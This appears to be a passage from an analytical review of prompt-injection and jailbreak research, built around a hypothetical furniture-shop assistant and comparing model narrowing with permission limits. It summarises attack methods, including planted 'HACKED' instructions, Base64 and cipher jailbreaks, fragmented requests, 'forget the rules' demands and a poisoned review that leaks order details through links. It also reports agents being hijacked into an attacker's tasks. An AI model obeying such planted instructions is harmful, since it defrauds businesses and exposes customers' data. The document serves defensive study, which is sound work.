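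The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher and built models for seven tasks, including translation, spotting toxic comments and summarising reviews. With 400 training examples, each model came within 2% of the teacher's quality. For tasks with little data, they used GPT-4 to generate 800 inputs from a single real one, and the results still reached 96% of the teacher's quality.

They then planted text telling the models to print only the word "HACKED". The best attack for each task and position succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Attacks on the Jatmo models succeeded on only 2 of 23,400 inputs. Both were in review summarisation, and the planted text was much longer than the reviews around it.

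These attacks were probably a weak test of Jatmo. Piet and colleagues used thirteen attacks for each task and had picked ten of them because they worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker trying to break a Jatmo model would instead look for attacks that worked on that model.

### The 2025 retest

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried a more systematic attack. They used the Jatmo method to train three open base models to summarise beauty product reviews in groups of three. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same examples. They generated the attacks with a modified version of HOUYI, a tool that repeatedly recombines and rewords injected instructions. With these attacks, they tried to make the model either add "pwned" to the end of its summary or reveal the current date.

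| Model | Added the word (%) | Revealed the date (%) | Average (%) | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Jatmo | 13.80 | 5.55 | 9.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo | 16.66 | 5.55 | 11.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5 4B, Jatmo | 26.38 | 23.61 | 25.00 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.88 |

The Jatmo models were much harder to hijack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but far from immune. If 10% to 25% of attacks succeed, a shop that lets anyone post a review is poorly protected, since an attacker can post several.

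The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to interpret because that model is far larger than the other three and comes from a different company, as well as being the only one with instruction tuning. Its 100% failure rate does support Piet and colleagues' prediction that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on a single task wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the model would already be able to interpret many other tasks.

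Suri and McCrae also conclude that models which write better summaries are easier to hijack, but the evidence is weak. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so its score of 0.88 partly measures similarity to its own output. The other three models rank in the order the claim predicts, but each was tested on only 72 attacks of each type. Llama's average attack success rate is higher than the smallest Qwen model's by only two successes out of 144. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had 36 successes, which is harder to attribute to chance, although many of the attacks were variants of one another. The automatic checks were also crude. They searched for "pwned" at the end of the reply, or for anything resembling a date, so a weak summariser that copied the end of its input might have been counted as hijacked.

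Suri and McCrae suggest that these models followed instructions because base models learn from text that includes tutorials and how-to pages, which are full of commands such as "append" and "ignore". Jatmo's own training may also be partly responsible. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a base model on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from titles or solving school maths problems, can make it follow other kinds of instructions. If so, developers can't be sure that leaving general instructions out of the training data will stop a model from following them.

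The retest also gave one of the clearest examples of an unused ability causing a problem. When an injected instruction contained words such as "python" or "script", the summarisers often stopped summarising and wrote irrelevant code. They had learned to write code from their early training text, and fine-tuning on beauty reviews hadn't removed that ability. Mixed-language instructions also sometimes succeeded.

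However, Suri and McCrae don't report how often this happened, and an irrelevant block of code isn't what the attacker asked for. Piet and colleagues wouldn't count it as a successful injection, because someone who controls the reviews can always spoil the summary. A summary that turns into code would embarrass the furniture shop, but one that includes the attacker's link would be much more serious.

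### Training a model to stay on topic

Jatmo needs a separate model for every instruction, so the furniture shop would have to narrow its main assistant by scoping instead. Yunis and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general model. They tested the system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, preference training, Circuit Breakers, and a probe that allows or blocks each request based on the model's internal states.

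A scoped assistant has to refuse kinds of request that its developers never thought of. To test whether a model could do this, the researchers trained it with some kinds of off-topic request and then tested it on others. In one version, the model's job was six text tasks, such as summarising and continuing a dialogue. In the other, its job was to solve maths problems and work out what simple programs do.

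| Method | Text job: unfamiliar requests refused (%) | Text job: proper requests refused (%) | Maths job: unfamiliar requests refused (%) | Maths job: proper requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| Preference training | 54 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 79 | 10 | 96 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 54 | 7 | 64 | 26 |
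| Probe | 91 | 19 | 93 | 4 |

After ordinary fine-tuning for the text job, the model refused 95% of off-topic requests of the kinds it had trained on, but only 28% of unfamiliar ones, which is worse than with the system prompt alone. A lack of variety in the training data probably explains much of this drop. The model with the text job had seen only two kinds of forbidden request, while the one with the maths job had seen six, and every trained method did better with the maths job. In the study's other experiments, ordinary fine-tuning also improved a lot as the forbidden examples became more varied. The exact figures are uncertain, because the unfamiliar requests came from only two collections and the results varied widely.

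Circuit Breakers worked better on unfamiliar requests, but its refusals are strange. One model trained this way repeated the word "TV" over and over when asked to write a letter to its younger self. The researchers counted such output as a refusal. If the model mistook a furniture customer's question for an off-topic one, the customer might get the same reply, which is worse than a polite apology. The method was also difficult to tune, and small changes in training length could make it much better or worse.

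Yunis and colleagues then attacked the scoped models, assuming that a user could change only their own message. The seven attacks included a fake second system prompt, an opening exchange on a permitted topic, and an attacking model that repeatedly rewrote the request. The system prompt and ordinary fine-tuning held up poorly, and preference training also had many failures. Circuit Breakers and the probe did best, though the probe tended to refuse permitted requests. The researchers conclude that "none of these methods are even close to perfect".

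One of their attacks encoded the request in Base64, and it got past every method. But the replies were mostly generic greetings or invalid Base64, so the attacker gained nothing. Mistral-7B seems to have been too weak to use Base64, much like GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study by Wei and colleagues. A scoping test that counts only refusals can therefore make a harmless failure look like a successful attack.

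These results mainly measure how reliably a scoped model refuses, not whether a model without the unwanted abilities would be safer. The requests were also harmless, so the study doesn't show whether scoping affects refusals of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

Testing a model against known attacks can't rule out a new one. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Let *L*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model answers the prompt *x* with the text *y*, and let *F* be the set of answers that the deployer wants to rule out. The model is "domain-certified" at level *ε* if

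*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *ε* for every prompt *x* and every answer *y* in *F*.

They get this guarantee by pairing a large general model, *L*, with a small guide model, *G*, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain and nothing else. The general model reads the customer's message and writes an answer. The guide never sees the message. It only estimates how probable the answer is as a piece of text from the domain. The system, called VALID, sends the answer to the customer if

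log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*

where *N* is the answer's length in tokens and *k* is a limit that the deployer chooses. Otherwise the general model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer. Emde and colleagues prove that the whole system, *M*, satisfies

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*kN*</sup> · *T* · *G*(*y*).

An answer can pass the check only if the general model's probability of writing it is at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup> times the guide's. The system gets *T* chances to write the answer, so the total probability is at most *T* times the probability on one try. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt *x*, so no wording can raise it.

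Suppose the general model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is about sofas, but only 0.01 if it is Python. With *k* = 2, an answer passes if the general model's probability per token is at most four times the guide's. The sofa answer passes with a ratio of 2, and the Python answer fails with a ratio of 10. An attacker could look for a prompt that lowers the general model's probability for the Python until the ratio falls below 4, but then the general model would hardly ever write that exact answer. For ten tokens of Python, the chance of getting that answer in a single try is at most 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

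The guarantee makes the system less useful for its intended task. In their medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the general model and a guide with 184 million parameters trained only on medical questions and answers. Without the check, the system scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. Certifying it at *ε* = 10⁻⁵ reduced the score to 66.7%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ to 47.7%, because the check rejected more correct answers. The deployer also has to train the guide and run it on every answer. Using the guide alone would be simpler, but it performed much worse.

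The limit *ε* applies to each exact text separately, so even a tiny *ε* can leave a much larger chance of getting some forbidden answer. For example, a Python script that does a particular thing can be written in a great many ways. If a million versions each had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of getting one of them would be 10⁻⁴, and there may be far more than a million. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the probabilities of all forbidden answers, so they report the worst case in a finite sample of those answers.

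The check also makes mistakes because the guide doesn't have access to the prompt. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. This would pass because it is a normal answer about tax returns. Conversely, the check might reject a furniture assistant's correct reply if it contains an order number, because the general model can copy the number from the customer's record with near certainty, while the guide has to predict every digit without it. A long reply would be more likely to pass, since the check averages over its length.

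Unlike scoping by refusal, this method uses a narrow model. If the guide had learned from the whole web, it would assign Python a much higher probability, and the limit would be too loose to be useful. This is good evidence that narrowness can protect against off-task use and some jailbreaks. It wouldn't stop the refund scam, because a furniture guide would assign a high probability to a message approving store credit.

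### Switching off part of the model

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose reducing what the general model itself can compute. They apply the principle of least privilege to the model's internal calculations, using three components. A monitor collects signals about each request, such as its content or the user's role. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege level, *g*. An enforcer then limits the model to that level while it answers.

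The enforcer works on the weights, which a model stores in large grids of numbers called matrices. The researchers replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*. This product is a sum of simple pieces, each made by multiplying one column of *B* by the matching row of *A*. At privilege level *g*, the model uses only the first *g* pieces:

*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*<sub>*g*</sub>*A*<sub>*g*</sub>

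Here *B*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th column of *B* and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*th row of *A*. Raising *g* adds pieces without changing the earlier ones, so the deployer can restore the full model at any time. Cutting pieces from an ordinary model ruined its performance, so the researchers trained each model further, using both the full setting of *g* and a randomly chosen lower one at every step.

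Lowering *g* everywhere makes a model worse in general, starting with its performance on hard problems. To remove particular knowledge, Rauba and colleagues lowered it only in selected parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that they had first trained on about a billion tokens of general text. A search program tried combinations of settings to find ones that reduced scores on chemistry exam questions, and it penalised any that lowered another subject's score by more than one percentage point. It found some settings that suppressed chemistry alone and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology. The researchers report no loss in the other subjects they checked, including physics and maths.

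They also tested whether lowering *g* removes an ability or just hides it. They trained Pythia-1B, another small model, to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced, then told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead. At high settings of *g*, the model stopped giving correct answers, but a probe could still read them from its internal states. At low settings, the probe did little better than guessing. This suggests the model was no longer computing the answer, although a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated way.

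However, the bracket experiment isn't direct evidence about chemistry. It reduced the model's capacity until the model failed at the task even when prompted normally, whereas the chemistry experiment made selective cuts and measured only exam scores. A model that does badly on chemistry questions may still contain some chemistry knowledge that a different prompt might elicit.

Rauba and colleagues didn't test their restricted models against attackers. They argue that rewording a prompt can't recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises the privilege level, but they accept in their impact statement that clever prompting or further training may recover such abilities. The allocator could also be a weak point. Some of the allocators they tested start at a low level and raise it when the model is uncertain. This saved a lot of capacity in one text-matching task, where the average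 level was about a fifth of the maximum, but accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 90%. A request in cipher would probably make the model uncertain too, and such an allocator would then give it more capacity. The furniture shop could avoid this by fixing the level in advance, if the assistant could still do its job at that level.

It is also unclear whether selective cuts would work as neatly for other abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a model's skills often don't sit in separate parts that a developer can remove. They tried extra training that pushes the wanted skills into removable parts while the model unlearns others. Separating fiction from the ability to follow a customer's complaint could be much harder than separating chemistry from maths.

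### A password game with broad and narrow chatbots

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks by people rather than programs. Gandalf is an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three OpenAI models. The first version was a general assistant, the second discussed only certain topics, much like a support bot, and the third summarised text that contained the player's attack. Over about five weeks, 15,448 players sent nearly 280,000 prompts.

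The game had six levels with different defences. The table shows how many levels players solved on average:

| Version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Limited topics | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summariser | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Players solved 7–25% fewer levels with the limited-topic chatbot than with the general one, and 26–35% fewer with the summariser. Pfister and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so differences between the players are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers take them as encouraging evidence for using models in narrower roles.

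But only the system prompt made the roles narrower, so the limited-topic chatbot had the same abilities as the general assistant. In one example from the game, a player gets around a filter by asking for the password backwards. That attack would fail on a model that couldn't spell backwards, but a system prompt can't remove the skill. The result shows that telling a model to do one job can make it harder to manipulate, even if it loses no abilities. The summariser also received the attack in a different way, so its narrow job may not be the only reason it was harder to beat.

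The pattern reversed on the final level, which combined several defences. Only 2.9% of players who reached that level with the general assistant beat it, compared with 6.3% for the summariser and 6.4% for the limited-topic chatbot. The narrower versions may have filtered out weaker players earlier, leaving a more skilled group at the end. Random assignment can't correct for this filtering, because players were assigned before the game began.

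Gandalf also tests only one goal, extracting a secret from the system prompt. Getting a free script, a phishing page or a refund is a different goal. The furniture shop can avoid leaking secrets from its prompt by not putting any there. Strict prompts also have a drawback. When the researchers gave the general assistant a long defensive prompt, its answers to ordinary questions became noticeably shorter, even when it didn't refuse.

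### Separating breadth from obedience

The methods do quite different things to the abilities that a job doesn't need, so their results bear on different questions:

| Method | What happens to unneeded abilities | What the results mainly test |
|---|---|---|
| Jatmo | Never gains general instruction-following from fine-tuning, but keeps others, such as coding | Obedience to instructions |
| System prompt, including Gandalf | Keeps them, with an order to refuse | Obedience to the deployer |
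| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | Keeps them, but learns to refuse | Reliability of refusals |
| Circuit Breakers | Keeps them in the original weights, but an add-on disrupts their use | Reliability of blocking |
| Probe | Keeps them behind a filter | Reliability of blocking |
| VALID | Keeps them, but a narrow guide model blocks the output | Breadth of the guide |
| Lowering *g* | Loses them, at least partly, until the deployer raises *g* | Breadth, without attackers |

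Jatmo is the hardest to classify because general instruction-following is itself a very broad ability, so a model that lacks it is narrower in an important sense. But Jatmo's success doesn't show that removing the ability to write verse or code would help. In Suri and McCrae's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same single-task training and obeyed every attack. Chen and colleagues' defensive training also showed that a model can learn to ignore planted instructions without becoming narrower. Most of Jatmo's protection is therefore better explained by its not obeying instructions than by its narrower range of abilities, although the two studies used different models and attacks.

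A fairer test of breadth would give two copies of one base model the same amount of instruction tuning and the same refusal training, but teach one copy five kinds of task and the other fifty. Researchers would then check that both did the five shared tasks equally well, and attack each with methods suited to it. If the five-task copy resisted better, the difference in breadth would be the likely reason.

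Such a test may be difficult to run. In experiments on an artificial task, Michaud and colleagues found that a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill. The five-task copy might therefore be worse at its own job, and any difference in security could arise because it is less capable. Both copies would also start with whatever the base model had learned about code, ciphers and fiction. To keep that knowledge out of the narrow copy, the researchers would have to train it from scratch on narrower text, and it might then not understand customers well enough to be useful.

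## What a successful attack yields: abilities against permissions

Even a fair test of breadth would measure only how often attacks succeed. The furniture shop also needs to know what an attacker gains from a successful attack. A free Python script costs the shop a fraction of a cent, a wrongly approved refund costs it up to $50, and leaked order details may cost a customer far more. Some of these gains depend on the model's abilities and others on the assistant's permissions.

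### The jailbreak tax

A visitor who disguises a request for a phishing page might get the model to agree but receive a useless page. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality and found a way to measure it.

Researchers can't easily grade a bomb design, so Nikolić and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They told or trained Llama models to refuse questions about maths or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs, which set off the model's own safety training. They then ran eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

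jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. One jailbreak, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the first complies, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Another, which shows the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers, reduced it very little. For most attacks, the relative loss of accuracy was about as large in the 405-billion-parameter Llama as in the 8-billion one.

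Researchers at Anthropic got a different result in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers, to five Claude models and tested them on multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mainly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7% (7.1 points). An audit of one benchmark showed that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku couldn't, and that models did better when they decoded the cipher correctly.

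The two studies used different types of jailbreak, which may explain why model size helped in only one of them. The 2025 attacks that reduced performance most had another model rewrite the request, and if the rewriting garbles a maths problem, even a very strong model can't recover the original. The 2026 jailbreaks used fixed templates and codes, which keep the question intact for any model able to read it.

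The tax also depended on the task. Across all the Claude models, it averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test of a longer task with tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%. A phishing page probably takes less reasoning than that longer task, so a visitor who jailbreaks a strong model might get a page nearly as good as the model can write. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks.

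All the models are general, so these results concern capability level rather than narrowness. They suggest that a shop shouldn't count on the model answering a disguised request badly. A model that had never learned to write web pages wouldn't produce one for the visitor, however the request was disguised.

### Hijacked agents that don't finish the job

Agents can also start following an attacker's instructions but fail to complete them. WASP, a 2025 benchmark, tests web agents on working copies of Reddit and the software site GitLab, where an attacker can only post content as an ordinary user. The agent's user gives it a simple task, such as commenting on a post, while the attacker plants instructions to delete a project or change the account's email address. The benchmark records both whether the agent deviates from the user's task and whether it completes the attacker's.

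OpenAI's o1 turned away from the user's task in 86% of 84 tests but completed the attacker's in only 17%. GPT-4o mini, in the same software, turned away in 54% and never completed the attacker's task. When the benchmark's creators reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand, they saw it click on unrelated parts of the page or return to the user's task. They call this kind of failure "security through incompetence", and it offers less protection as agents improve.

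Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured partial success more finely. They listed the *K* tool calls that each attack in AgentDojo required, then counted how many of them, *M*, the agent made in order from the first. Progress is *M*/*K*. One attack required six calls. The agent had to list the channels in a workplace chat, read four of them and post the messages on a website. An agent that did everything except post the messages scored 5/6, or 0.83, even though the attack failed.

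Among Qwen3 models, usefulness and risk rose together at first. The 0.6-billion-parameter model completed 10.2% of ordinary tasks and 0.1% of attacks, while the 4-billion model completed 30.8% and 41.8%. The smallest model probably completed so few attacks because it could do little of anything. But the 14-billion model completed 27.7% of ordinary tasks and only 18.7% of attacks, so a larger model wasn't always riskier.

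The drop at 14 billion parameters is harder to interpret. Zhu and Yang trained their attack-writing model against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the attacks may have suited that model best. They also report a completion rate of 54.0% for what appears to be the same model in another experiment, so the usefulness figures are rough.

An assistant's incompetence would do little to protect the furniture shop. Most of WASP's attacks take several steps on unfamiliar pages. But approving a refund takes one tool call and putting order details into a link takes one sentence, so any assistant that can do its job can do both.

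### Customers who ask for too much

Zhang tested how readily customer service assistants give in to people seeking undue refunds, discounts and other favours. The benchmark's 100 attack messages, covering ten kinds of business, were each sent to five models. Two language models scored the first reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

| Type of business | Successful attacks (%) |
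|---|---|
| Airline | about 56 |
| Hotel front desk | about 28 |
| Bank, car dealer, electronics shop | about 13 to 17 |
| Housing, healthcare, second-hand marketplace | about 2 to 6 |

After adjusting for the type of business and the judge, Zhang estimated that attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 is newer and more able than GPT-4o, yet attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often. Claude Opus 4.1, also a strong model, had the lowest rate.

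The assistants had no tools, and a score of 4 means only that the assistant agreed to the request while admitting that it couldn't carry it out. The 56% for airlines therefore measures how often the assistant promised or agreed to something, not how often money was paid. Each business's figure also comes from only about ten messages, and the messages and system prompts differed between businesses. For example, one shop's prompt explicitly banned new discounts and encoded instructions, while the airline's only told the assistant to apply policy fairly and keep goodwill within unstated limits. The ranking may reflect these differences as much as anything specific to airlines.

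Some of the messages were attempts to get private data rather than money, and some did not rely on ordinary conversation. The most effective tactic, which succeeded 26% of the time, was to split a request into fragments for the model to join, sometimes in several languages or in the style of a computer program. A furniture assistant has little need to piece together requests like these. Encoded or otherwise obscured requests succeeded 12% of the time, as did role-play, such as customers posing as managers. Blunt demands to forget the rules, or claims that the customer is always right, succeeded 10% of the time.

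Narrowing a model might therefore weaken the best of these tactics, but the blunt demands would remain. Success in a tenth of attempts is enough for an attacker who can easily try again. Measuring only first replies also leaves out what a real fraudster could achieve by persisting. In Nakash and colleagues' tests, attackers could keep talking and had to get an airline agent to take a real unauthorised action, and they succeeded far more often.

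### Data, tools and ways out

People who emphasise permissions assume that some attacks will succeed. The damage then depends on what data the assistant can see, which tools it can use and how it can send information out. The planted bookcase review works only if the assistant can read the review, see the customer's order and produce a link to the attacker's site. If the shop removes any one of these kinds of access, the attack fails, even if the model would obey the review completely.

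OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the usual name for having too much of this access. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, divides it into three causes:

- **Excessive functionality** means that the assistant has tools, or functions within tools, that its job doesn't require.
- **Excessive permissions** means that those tools have too much access to other systems, such as the right to change a database that the assistant only needs to read.
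- **Excessive autonomy** means that the assistant can take high-impact actions without anyone checking them.

"Functionality" here refers to the tools connected to a model, so it includes an unneeded function for sending email but not an unneeded ability to write sonnets. In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises a user's email also has a function for sending messages, and a malicious email makes it forward private information to the attacker. The developer could prevent this without changing the model, by using a tool that can only read email, by logging in with read-only access, or by making the user press "send".

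SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. It ranked sixth in 2025. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but a ranking by experts doesn't measure losses.

Zhu and Yang's results give a reason to disconnect unneeded tools. The researchers checked whether attacks worked more often when they used the same tools as the user's task, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.009). The agents seem to have been about as likely to carry out an attack when its tools had nothing to do with the task. If software had switched those tools off, the attacks that relied on them would have failed.

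Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways of building agents to meet this aim, at least in part:

1. **Action selector.** The model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
2. **Plan, then execute.** The model decides which tools to use before it reads any outside material. A planted instruction can't add a step, though it may still change the contents of one, such as the text of an email.
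3. **Map and reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something harmless, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers.
4. **Two models.** One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools.
5. **Code, then execute.** The model writes a short program for the whole task, and the program handles the untrusted text.
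6. **Context minimisation.** The software deletes the customer's message once it has produced a database query, so the message can't influence the final reply.

The shop could use the third method for reviews. One copy of the model would read each review separately and tick boxes such as "sturdy" or "easy to assemble", and ordinary software would count the ticks. A planted review could still praise a bad bookcase, but so could an ordinary fake review. The shop would lose some detail, since a customer couldn't ask about a problem that has no box.

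All six methods narrow what the system can do, however broad the model inside it is. They limit information and actions and leave the model's unused abilities intact. The model that ticks the boxes could still write a sonnet, but the software would discard it.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the two-model method. Their software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page with labelled blanks before the page reaches the agent. To get information from a blank, the agent queries a second model, which can return only a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a list. Strengthened versions of the WASP attacks never succeeded against this system. On ten specially built websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with the blanks as without,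 and tasks cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much.

These are strong general models, and the defence removed none of their abilities. It does require someone to label the untrusted parts correctly, which should be easy for a shop that owns its website and knows which text its customers wrote. A planted review could still fool the second model into answering "true" when the agent asks whether a bookcase is sturdy, but that answer can't be used to send an order number to another website.

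*ceLLMate* (2025) tested limits enforced in the browser, assuming that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. It used scripts to directly carry out the 12 attacks WASP includes for GitLab, and the limits blocked all 12. This is a small test on one website, but the result doesn't depend on how well any model resists persuasion, so a more capable model shouldn't change it.

### Four versions of the furniture assistant

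Suppose the shop can choose between its current general model and a narrow one that discusses furniture and orders just as well but can do nothing else. Nobody has shown how to build such a narrow model, and a general model that merely refuses other requests doesn't qualify. The shop can also choose whether the assistant approves refunds of up to $50 or passes every refund request to a member of staff. These two choices give four versions of the assistant, all of which can look up orders, read reviews and include links in their answers.

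| Attack | Broad model, can refund | Broad model, can't refund | Narrow model, can refund | Narrow model, can't refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Python script | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Phishing page | Survives if the jailbreak works | Survives if the jailbreak works | Fails | Fails |
| Refund on forbidden terms | Survives, up to $50 each | Yields only a promise | Survives, up to $50 each | Yields only a promise |
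| Planted review that leaks an order | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Cutting abilities stops the first two attacks, and cutting refund authority stops most of the third. Neither stops the fourth, because the narrow model still reads the review and writes the link, and the leak doesn't depend on refund authority. The shop would have to restrict something else, such as by having its software delete links to other websites. It should also block outside images. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an image address can carry data to an attacker as soon as the image loads on the customer's screen, without a click.

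A chatbot's promise can also cause harm. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised. Removing the refund tool reduces the shop's risk, but the assistant may also need to tell customers that only staff can approve a refund.

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 people a month try to get a refund they aren't owed and 15% succeed, roughly Zhang's rate for the electronics shop. At $50 each, the shop loses $7,500 a month. If a narrower model stopped a third of the successful attempts, the loss would fall to $5,000. Lowering the refund limit to $20 would cut it to $3,000, and removing the model's refund authority would cut it to zero, apart from mistakes by staff. The saving from the narrower model is less certain, because fraudsters who lose one tactic may find another. A tool that pays at most $20 can't pay out $50 whatever tactic they use, although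 the shop would also need to limit the number of refunds per order so that customers couldn't ask again.

Removing the model's refund authority makes honest customers wait for staff. The shop could instead let the model keep the refund tool and have the payment software enforce the rules. The software could check that the customer has logged in, that the order belongs to her and that the shop hasn't already refunded it, then send the money only to the card she paid with. The customer who wanted store credit sent to an outside email address would fail however persuasive he was. A customer who lies about a broken lamp might still succeed, since no database records whether the lamp is broken.

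### When cutting abilities helps more

Restricting a model's permissions does little to stop attacks that seek only the text it produces. A chatbot that answers questions about sofa care from public pages, with no tools and no customer data, has almost no permissions to cut. Its attackers want free work, an embarrassing screenshot or harmful content, and message caps limit only the free work. Removing this chatbot's ability to write rude poems or phishing pages would help more than any change to its access.

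Abilities also matter more when a tool is open-ended. The shop's model can write Python, but nothing in the shop's system runs it, so a hijacked assistant can't use that skill to damage anything. If a developer added a tool that runs any program, the same skill could let an attacker search files or copy the customer database. OWASP recommends replacing such tools with ones that do a single thing, such as writing one kind of file. This removes most of the danger without changing the model's programming ability. But a coding assistant may need to run programs that nobody can list in advance. In that case, its developer can't limit it to single-purpose tools, and can't remove its programming ability either, because the assistant needs it to do its job.

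The case for removing an ability is therefore strongest when the job doesn't need it and it does its harm through text alone, as with the furniture assistant's ability to write phishing pages. Even then, most of the benefit may go to the shop, which avoids the embarrassment of having helped a criminal. If the same general model is available through many other businesses, the criminal can go to one of them.
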